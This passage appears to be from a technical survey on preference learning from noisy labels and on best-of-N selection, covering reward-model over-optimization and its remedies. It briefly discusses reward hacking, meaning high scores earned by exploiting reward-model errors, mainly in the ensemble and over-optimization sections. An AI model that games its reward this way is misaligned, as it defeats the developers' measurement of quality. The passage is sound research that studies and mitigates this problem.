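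A symmetric loss doesn't need a flip rate. It is any loss ℓ for which ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) equals a constant K. With random flips at rate e, its average is

(1 − e) × ℓ(Δ) + e × ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2e) × ℓ(Δ) + e × K.

If a loss is symmetric, meaning its values at score differences Δ and −Δ always add up to the same constant K, flipped labels only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same scores minimize it. The sigmoid loss is symmetric, with K = 1. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss isn't, because its two values add up to 1.39 when Δ is 0 and 3.10 when Δ is 3.

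However, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the rewards. It pushes the gap between two rewards as far as it will go, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Nishimori and colleagues show that the right order is enough to improve a policy on average, but the resulting policy may not be the best one under a KL penalty. They tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. With 40% of the labels flipped, the ordinary loss ordered 58.3% of test pairs correctly, the sigmoid loss 68.8%, and another symmetric loss 70.8%.

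### Results with corrected losses

The table gives win rates over the starting model in Wang and colleagues' experiments, averaged over the two models and two datasets.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary loss | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward model, label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Reward model, robust loss | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
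| Reward model, Wang and colleagues' loss | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO, ordinary loss | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| DPO, label smoothing | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| DPO, Wang and colleagues' loss | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Label smoothing helps little, as expected from the arithmetic. Robust DPO looks much better here than in other tests. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, Nishimori and colleagues measured win rates of 55.5% for DPO, 55.2% for robust DPO and 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) found a partial benefit from robust DPO. With 30% of labels flipped, robust DPO won 40.0% of comparisons against a model trained on the unflipped labels, compared with 34.5% for ordinary DPO and 29.9% for label smoothing.

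The results may differ because Wang and colleagues searched for the best setting of each method, while the other two studies gave robust DPO only the rate of added flips, which excludes errors already in the data. Training length may also matter.

The corrected losses also helped DPO when nobody had deliberately flipped any labels. They may have reduced the effect of labeling errors already in the data, or only stopped DPO from widening the reward gaps between responses too far, but we can't tell which from a win rate.

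### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Using a single flip rate assumes that careful and careless annotators make mistakes equally often. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their method, an example of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, starts with a guess at each answer, estimates how often each observer is right, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. In 2013, Chen and colleagues combined this idea with the Bradley–Terry model in a method called Crowd-BT.

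Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the same model to train language models. Each annotator has a reliability η, the probability that a recorded choice matches the true preference. If the model currently gives the recorded winner a probability P of being truly preferred, the probability that the record is correct is

w = P × η / [ P × η + (1 − P) × (1 − η) ].

Suppose two annotators, X and Y, each start with a reliability of 0.9 and judge the same four pairs. In each pair, the model favours one option with a probability of 88%. X chooses that option in all four pairs, and Y chooses it in two. One round then goes as follows.

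1. The algorithm weighs the records. A choice that agrees with the model gets w = 0.88 × 0.9 / (0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1) = 0.985. A choice that disagrees gets 0.12 × 0.9 / (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.1) = 0.55.
2. It updates the model with the loss −w log P − (1 − w) log(1 − P). Each of Y's two disagreements now pulls the model towards 55% for Y's choice instead of 100%.
3. It sets each annotator's reliability to the average weight of their records. X's rises to 0.985, and Y's falls to (2 × 0.985 + 2 × 0.55)/4 = 0.77.

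If the model's predictions stayed the same, Y's disagreements would get a weight of only 0.31 in the next round. Y's reliability would eventually settle at 0.5, where Y's votes no longer affect the model. If Y had agreed with the model on only one pair, Y's reliability would settle at about 0.17, and the algorithm would treat Y's vote for B as evidence for A.

Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure finds each annotator's true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. But the model learns from the same labels, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the algorithm to treat wrong labels as reliable. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B, came on data that doesn't identify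 annotators, where the method treated all labels as coming from one person. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving less weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, rather than from identifying unreliable annotators.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) stay closer to Dawid and Skene's method and estimate the true answers from the votes alone, before training. Each annotator has a 3 × 3 table giving the probability of recording A, B or a tie for each true answer, so the method can distinguish someone who overuses ties from someone who picks the wrong side. It then discards pairs whose most probable answer is a tie and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

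Training Llama-3-8B with DPO on the result raised its length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. The agreement weights alone gave 35.8%, while the estimated answers alone gave 37.5%, so most of the gain came from changing or removing labels. The share of MultiPref pairs that counted as ties rose from 12% under equal voting to 29%.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list in place of an annotator ID. Each of the six resulting "annotators" probably combines many people, yet the method still improved most scores. This is another reason to doubt that the gains measure how well the method identifies unreliable individuals.

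Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, instead multiply the reward gap by each worker's competence β, which runs from −1 to 1. They tested this on 250,249 judgements of which of two people looked older, where the true ages were known. Their method was 79.2% accurate, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which may explain the small gain. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, their method performed much better than the ordinary fit.

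### Weights for single comparisons

Even reliable annotators make mistakes, so Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own weight. At a weight of 1 the label counts in full, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, and the method lowers a weight only where the model's prediction contradicts the label strongly enough.

Having only one vote per pair limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. Suppose the true reward gap d is known and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible guess about whether a label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^d), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. Reliably identifying every flip in 20,000 comparisons would require gaps of around 10.

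Flips are usually less common than that, which makes an unexpected label harder to interpret. If 20% of labels are flipped and 88% of people prefer A, a recorded vote for B is a flip with probability

0.2 × 0.88 / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12) = 65%.

The other 35% of such votes come from people who really prefer B.

In simulations where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels, and 91% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. It helped much less when the flips depended on a feature of the content. In that case, the error in the direction of the learned preference was 0.57, compared with 0.59 for ordinary training and 0.15 for training on the correct labels.

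With a real language model, the method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped. Yet the trained model won 53% to 55% of comparisons against a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels, whether 10%, 20% or 30% of its own labels were flipped. A competing method, PLC-DPO, did equally well, although it corrected flipped pairs no more than unflipped ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no added flips. A high win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong.

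### Filtering and relabelling

Developers can also remove suspicious comparisons before or during training. Gao and colleagues found that filtering by confidence helped with certain kinds of error. They found that a stronger KL penalty generally did not help, and neither did more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, filter labels during training by comparing each one with the model's predictions for similar texts. The method matches labels to predictions, with a penalty that rises with the difference in meaning and in score. It matches only a fraction of the data, so the labels that fit worst with the predictions for similar texts have no influence. The method allows error rates to vary with content, but the developer must choose the fraction to keep.

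Pan and colleagues used an existing error detector to estimate the share of wrong labels in each dataset. The estimates ranged from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF to 48% for SHP, with HH-RLHF at 39%. The SHP figure is hard to believe as a flip rate. If 48% of labels were flipped at random, 10,000 comparisons would carry about as much information about which response is preferred as 16 correctly labeled ones. Yet in an experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, a simple scorer trained on 10,000 SHP pairs ordered 78% of test pairs correctly. The detector may have counted many correct labels as errors, because Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time, and a mediocre response can rightly win one pair and lose another.

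Relabelling keeps more of the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) began with 40 million public comparisons. In the first stage, people checked a small set using search engines, code execution and AI assistants, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers then trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it against the human labels. They retrieved up to eight new, similar pairs for each human-labelled pair the model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence.

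A group of language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, the best reward model and another trained only on human-checked data guided the selection of pairs from the remaining millions, without further human work. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

| Reward model (July 2025) | Parameters | Average of seven tests | Human preferences | Checkable answers |
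|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model | 27 billion | 71.2 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Best earlier open model in the comparison | 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 version | 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.6 | 75.1 |

All the new models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Liu and colleagues compared several 27-billion-parameter models built on Gemma and found that those with modified losses did worse on average than the original Skywork model, though they caution that this may not apply to other model families. The new models also had more data and newer base models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling. But Liu and colleagues report from separate tests that both the quality and the amount of data mattered.

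The gain was larger on checkable answers than on human preferences, as one would expect if the process corrects factual mistakes better than it settles matters of taste. Automatic selection keeps a pair without further checking when the reward model confidently agrees with the label, so it can miss mistakes that the model shares with the original annotator.

### When there is no single true label

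Most of these methods assume that each pair has one true preference and that a contrary vote is an error. That is reasonable when the question is which of two people is older or whether a program runs. Huang and colleagues say that their "latent true preference" is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but their method still trains on one answer per pair and discards the rest.

Suppose 80 annotators always prefer a detailed answer and 20 always prefer a short one. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit correctly predicts an 80–20 split. If the algorithm also estimates each annotator's reliability, it can fit every vote perfectly by giving the 80 a reliability of 1, the 20 a reliability of 0, and the detailed answer a 100% chance of being preferred. The minority's votes then count as evidence for detailed answers, and a divided population looks unanimous.

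The opposite solution fits equally well. If the 20 are perfectly reliable and the 80 are always wrong, every vote again has a probability of 1. Luo and colleagues note the same symmetry in their method, and start from an ordinary DPO fit so that training settles on the solution that treats most labels as correct. In the example, that solution treats the 80 as reliable because they are the larger group.

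A minority can lose its influence even if its members have good reliability scores. Suppose they agree with everyone else on most pairs and have a reliability of 0.8, but prefer short answers on the few pairs where length matters. If the model gives a 99% probability that the detailed answer is better, a vote for the short one gets a weight of 0.04, so the algorithm reverses the vote almost completely even though the annotator was not careless.

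Shejole and colleagues call a worker with a competence of −1 adversarial, but a worker who sincerely has the opposite taste produces the same votes as one who deliberately picks the worse response. Average win rates wouldn't reveal that a model ignores the minority's taste either, since a judge that shares the majority's taste would reward the model for doing so.

This worry arises in practice with MultiPref. Cao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both tested their methods on it, although differences of taste probably explain many of its disagreements. Huang and colleagues attribute the very low reliability scores there mainly to annotators who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

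Developers can measure annotators' reliability more safely with questions that have checked answers and with the repeated comparisons discussed earlier, because neither test penalizes an annotator merely for disagreeing with the majority.

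## Picking the best of many candidates with a learned reward

Every score a selector gives contains some error, so in best-of-N selection a response can come first because it is good, because its score is too high, or both. The top response in a large batch is therefore usually better than average, but not as good as its score suggests.

### When the errors follow a bell curve

Suppose the true quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The selector's score is the quality plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, then

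pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and

average gain from best-of-N = ρ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For N = 16, m(N) is 1.77. A selector that orders 75% of random pairs correctly has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, so best-of-16 gains about 1.25 standard deviations, while a perfect selector would gain 1.77.

At 75% accuracy, the selector's errors vary exactly as much as quality does. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores about 2.5 points above average, with 1.25 points coming from quality and 1.25 from error. With a more accurate selector, less of that lead comes from error.

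| Candidates | 65% accuracy | 75% accuracy | 85% accuracy | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 2.29 | 2.89 | 3.24 |

Errors of this kind make selection less efficient but never harmful. The 75% selector needs nearly 100 candidates to match a perfect selector with 16, but each extra candidate still helps a little.

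### When more candidates make the answer worse

Bell-curve errors are mild because very large ones are extremely rare. Suppose instead that a selector ranks ordinary responses perfectly but scores a flawed 1% of responses above all the others, perhaps because they cite impressive sources that don't exist. These flawed responses have a quality of −1. The selector still orders more than 98% of random pairs correctly, because few pairs contain a flawed response.

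| Candidates | Gain, bell-curve errors (75% accuracy) | Gain, fooled by 1% of responses (98% accuracy) | Chance that the second selector picks a flawed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 15% |
| 64 | 1.66 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 256 | 2.00 | −0.71 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.00 | over 99.9% |

The second selector is better with up to 16 candidates and much worse with 64 or more. A single flawed response in the batch is enough to make it choose wrongly, and a large batch almost certainly contains one.

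Errors in the learned reward can make selection fail even if they don't favour bad responses. If the errors are unrelated to quality but occasionally enormous (a heavy-tailed distribution), the highest-scoring response in a very large batch is the one with the largest error, so the average quality of the selected response falls back to that of a random one.

A systematic bias can also do more harm as the number of candidates grows. If the longer answer was better in every pair the annotators saw, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The highest-scoring answer among four candidates might then be a fuller one, but among 4,000 it might be far too long, and longer than any the annotators judged.

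### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Over-optimization means pursuing a learned score so hard that true quality stops rising or starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge true quality would have required a very large number of labels, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. The score from a smaller model is the proxy reward.

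As they selected harder on the proxy reward, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the curve followed

gold reward gained = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence between the selected and the original responses is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates before testing it with up to 60,000, so the fit above 1,000 candidates was a prediction.

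For reinforcement learning, the curve was d × (α − β log d) instead. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimization for the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits models trained with methods such as DPO when GPT-4-judged win rates replace the gold reward. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization.

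Gao and colleagues prove that the gold reward can't fall if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, so the decline must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, which fits this explanation if larger models generalize better.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the models substantially, whereas training on the same ones four times did not help.

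The gold reward was a model, so these curves show only the damage from learning the labels imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also differ from what people want. If annotators prefer confident mistakes, a proxy that copied their preferences perfectly would show no over-optimization in this experiment, even though its picks would get worse.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

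Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most K. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in true reward is at most

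σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer isn't selecting hard enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If the logarithm is smaller, selecting harder can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which responses are best.

The proof handles the two limits separately. For K, it starts from a policy that ignores the rewards, so the reward of the chosen response follows the original bell curve. By a standard inequality, a policy within a divergence of K from this one can raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K). For best-of-16 this limit is 1.92σ, not far above the 1.77σ that a perfect selector gains.

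The proof limits the gain from the data by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the others, so their expected reward is average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. Even a developer who knew exactly which of these was best would gain no more than about the maximum of 2pM draws from a bell curve, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

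Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to the bound. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and uses the M comparisons to compare every pair once and rank them all. For each prompt, the developer then draws a random group of relevant responses, small enough to stay within the KL limit, and picks the highest-ranked one. When K and the number of relevant responses are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always being correct, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same growth rate, though it may take more comparisons to reach it.

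The table gives the limit that the data set, in units of σ.

| Comparisons | Every response relevant (p = 1) | One in 1,000 relevant (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| 30,000 | 4.69 | 2.87 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 | 3.58 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59 | 4.17 |

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so the number of candidates, N, can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, pM. Ten times as much data would justify about ten times as many candidates, but the gain would rise only slowly.

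### The test with 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and grouped these into 300 pairs. The 70B model labelled all 300,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, enlarging the sets by adding prompts.

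They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each one, they tried many values of N, up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gain according to the 70B model. They then checked which function of M best described how this peak grew. For the smallest reward model, the share of variation explained (R²) was:

| Function of the number of comparisons M | R² |
|---|---|
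| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest model, it doesn't distinguish between log M and √(log M). For the 1.7B and 4B models, statistical tests favoured √(log M), with R² values of 0.989 and 0.972. The two functions have similar practical implications. If the √(log M) fit continued to hold, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add only about 30% as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did, or 37% if growth followed log M.

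In a second run with the two smaller reward models, the researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the 70B model's own ranking. The growth curve had the same shape, with R² values for best-of-N of 0.951 and 0.963, although log M fitted the smallest model slightly better, at 0.954. These flips do less harm than uniformly random ones would, because under Bradley–Terry most of them fall on pairs of nearly equal quality. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a selector can tolerate a third of its labels being wrong when annotators make mistakes on clear-cut pairs.

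The result also held when they replaced best-of-N with a softer rule, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

The R² values support the formula more as a description of these experiments than as an explanation of them, because the experiments don't fully match the theory. In the theory, comparisons reveal nothing about responses that nobody compared, but in the experiment no test response had appeared in any comparison, so all the gain came from the network's ability to generalize from similar texts. The number p represents this ability, and nobody has measured it. The rewards for individual prompts also weren't exactly bell-shaped.

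The 70B model also assigned each response a single, fixed reward, whereas real annotators differ in taste and share biases. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with actual policy training as future work.

### Does accuracy on test pairs predict good selection?

Developers usually choose a selector by its accuracy on held-out pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfectly accurate selector, best-of-N always picks the best candidate. Below 100% accuracy, how well the selector does depends on which pairs it ranks wrongly.

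Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound how much the selector's errors can lower the win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats a random response from the same language model. If the selector misorders a share ε of random pairs from that model, its errors lower the win rate by at most about N × ε × log(1/ε). The factor N appears because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as before, including responses the selector overrates. A second term in the bound covers the risk that N is too small to find a good response.

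The bound describes the worst case. At 75% accuracy, it allows a total loss with only four candidates, although the selector with bell-curve errors keeps improving well beyond four. The selector that was fooled by 1% of responses had an ε of only 0.017, but N × ε exceeds 1 by N = 64, and selection was going wrong by then. High accuracy guarantees good selection only when N is small compared with 1/ε.

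A reward model's accuracy predicts fairly well how good its selections will be when the number of candidates, N, is moderate. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test of 1,865 prompts, mostly with one correct response and three wrong ones. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, covering mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following. The correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average score of the responses it picked was 0.87.

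This correlation is strong evidence that the test can separate good selectors from poor ones, but weaker evidence that it can tell which of two good ones is better, because the 113 models varied widely in quality and such variation tends to raise a correlation. The evidence is also limited because most of the seven tests have checkable answers, and 16 candidates may be too few to expose rare but severe errors.

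Smaller experiments give similar results. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models trained on labels from a weaker model. Models trained with the best of its three methods picked the top response out of four about 2 percentage points more often than those trained with the simplest, and pairwise accuracy put the three methods in the same order. *RMGAP* reports the two measures separately because picking the best response is a stricter test, in which misjudging a single alternative is enough to fail. A reward model with an independent 79% chance of ranking the best response above each of three alternatives would pick that response only 49% of the time.

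Accuracy is a worse guide when the test pairs come from language models other than the one being improved. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models on different mixtures of pairs and treated an existing reward model's preferences as correct. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, ordered 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs written by the language model being improved. Another, trained only on that language model's own responses, ordered 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the language model's pairs correctly.

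A selector chooses among the language model's own responses, so the second figure in each pair is the relevant one. With bell-curve errors, 76.2% accuracy would promise a best-of-16 gain of 1.29 standard deviations, while 58.7% would give 0.48 and 66.0% would give 0.85. A developer who relied on the public dataset would pick the wrong reward model and expect far too much of it. (This is the problem that connectivity, discussed earlier, measures.)

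### Why reinforcement learning is different

A reward model's accuracy is a weaker predictor of how well it will work for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N. Razin and colleagues prove that learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. They built such a model by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter language model trained with it improved significantly more slowly than when trained with less accurate reward models. Best-of-N would have picked the same responses with the squeezed rewards as with the original ones.

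Across the reward models compared, the spread of rewards correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data. Accuracy correlated negatively with that improvement, partly because the comparison included the squeezed model. Given enough training, less accurate rewards can still lose their early advantage, because true reward under them levels off sooner and may start to fall.

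Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models for reinforcement learning. Those that scored anywhere from 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good language models. But even high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when the two had started from different language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. A benchmark score is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model to pick among candidates, but a poor one for choosing a reward model to train with.

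### Selecting across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the best 30% of all responses across thousands of prompts. Accuracy within each prompt can then be misleading. Suppose the responses to one prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 3, and those to another deserve 2 and 1. A reward model that orders both pairs correctly but adds 10 points to every score for the second prompt will rank the two worst responses highest. Bradley–Terry training doesn't prevent this, because it leaves undetermined a constant added to all the scores for a prompt.

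Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on human ratings from 0 to 4. One version learned only the rating differences between responses to the same prompt, while the other also learned each prompt's average rating. The first version ordered slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version was used to select the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the first version's selections had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

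The undetermined constants are not always arbitrary in practice. For six public reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores must therefore have carried some information about which prompts had received good responses, even in models trained only on comparisons. Developers can't count on this, because the training loss doesn't require it.

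### Fewer candidates or a softer choice

The simplest remedy for over-optimization is to sample fewer candidates. For the selector that overrates 1% of responses, the best number is about 16. Sriraman and Block prove that when the developer knows only the selector's pairwise error, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves close to the highest win rate any method can. Choosing N is difficult because the selector's scores keep rising after quality has started to fall. The developer needs an independent check, such as having people compare responses picked from 16 candidates with responses picked from 256.

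Sriraman and Block also propose a rule that is less sensitive to the number of candidates. The developer picks at random from a fixed top share, such as the top sixteenth, instead of taking the top response. With 1,000 candidates, that means picking one of the top 63. No response can become much more than 16 times as likely as it was before selection, however many candidates the developer samples. The table compares the rules for the two selectors from the earlier example.

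| Rule | Gain, bell-curve errors (75% accuracy) | Gain, fooled by 1% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.00 |
| Random pick from the top sixteenth of 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.55 |

The softer rule beats best-of-16 in both cases and prevents the collapse, because only about one in six of the top responses is flawed. But if the errors are mild, it loses much of the gain from 1,000 candidates. The developer also still has to choose the share, which is no easier than choosing N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more common where a decline at large N isn't a concern.

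A more complex method penalizes moving far from the original distribution of responses. Sriraman and Block report that Audrey Huang and colleagues, including Block, proved in 2025 that this method is better than best-of-N when the aim is a high average reward and the selector's scores are close to the true rewards. In their experiments, however, best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better or needed fewer samples. Sriraman and Block prove that the method can do much worse than their own rule when the aim is a high win rate.

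Maximizing win rate can conflict with maximizing average reward. A selector that picks an excellent answer 99 times and a disastrous one once has a very high win rate, but its average reward may be poor. For medical advice, a developer would probably care more about the average, and Sriraman and Block show that a low pairwise error can't guarantee a good average.

In reinforcement learning, the usual safeguard is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had an effect like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

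### Several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. If the errors are normally distributed and each model is 75% accurate, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the best-of-16 gain from 1.25 to 1.58. But reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to have the same errors. If half of the error variance is shared, four models would give a gain of 1.39, and even an unlimited number would give only 1.44.

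A more cautious method scores each response by the lowest of the models' scores. This protects against choosing a flawed response as long as at least one model gives it a low score. It doesn't help with biases that annotators share, such as giving longer responses undeserved credit, because every model learns those from the labels.

Experiments seem to support this reasoning. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such groups of models, known as ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles help reduce over-optimization.

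### Choosing which pairs to label

The remedies so far leave the selector's errors in place. A developer who can afford more labels can try to correct them by choosing the pairs whose labels would improve the selector most. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the usual methods for choosing pairs use the wrong quantity. Suppose a reward model has the following estimates for three pairs.

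| Pair | Estimated reward gap | Margin of error | Margin of error minus size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | ±2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | ±1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | ±0.3 | −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2 |

A method that selects the pair with the greatest uncertainty would label pair 1, although the better response is already clear, and one that selects the most closely matched pair would label pair 3. Zhao and Jun choose pair 2, which has the largest value in the last column, because its order is the least settled.

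The saving can be large when most pairs are easy. In one of their examples, there are d pairs, and labelling one reveals nothing about the others. One pair has a small gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing uncertainty evenly takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while their method takes a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

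Zhao and Jun tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a scoring layer, choosing 50 pairs at a time. Over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out choices more accurately on average than five alternatives, including choosing pairs at random. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and used two larger reward models to judge the results. The method did better than every alternative at all three labelling budgets, but some differences were within the margin of error.

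The method aims to order every pair correctly, which isn't quite necessary for picking the best response. Confusing two nearly equal responses does almost no harm, yet such pairs take the most labels to settle, and annotators often have no firm preference between them. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model that developers train with it.

For best-of-N, the most useful pairs to label may be those containing responses the selector picked. In the example with 1% flawed responses, 100 random pairs would contain about two flawed responses. If the selector instead picked one response from each of 100 batches of 256, about 92 of the 100 picks would be flawed, and an annotator who could recognize the flaw would discover the problem almost immediately.

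Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of a similar approach for reinforcement learning, in which developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model after each of k rounds. If the constants in their formula stay the same and the distances from each round add up, the final gold reward rises by β × d × log k. The gain comes entirely from correcting the errors that cause the decline, and it depends on annotators recognizing responses that the reward model overrates.
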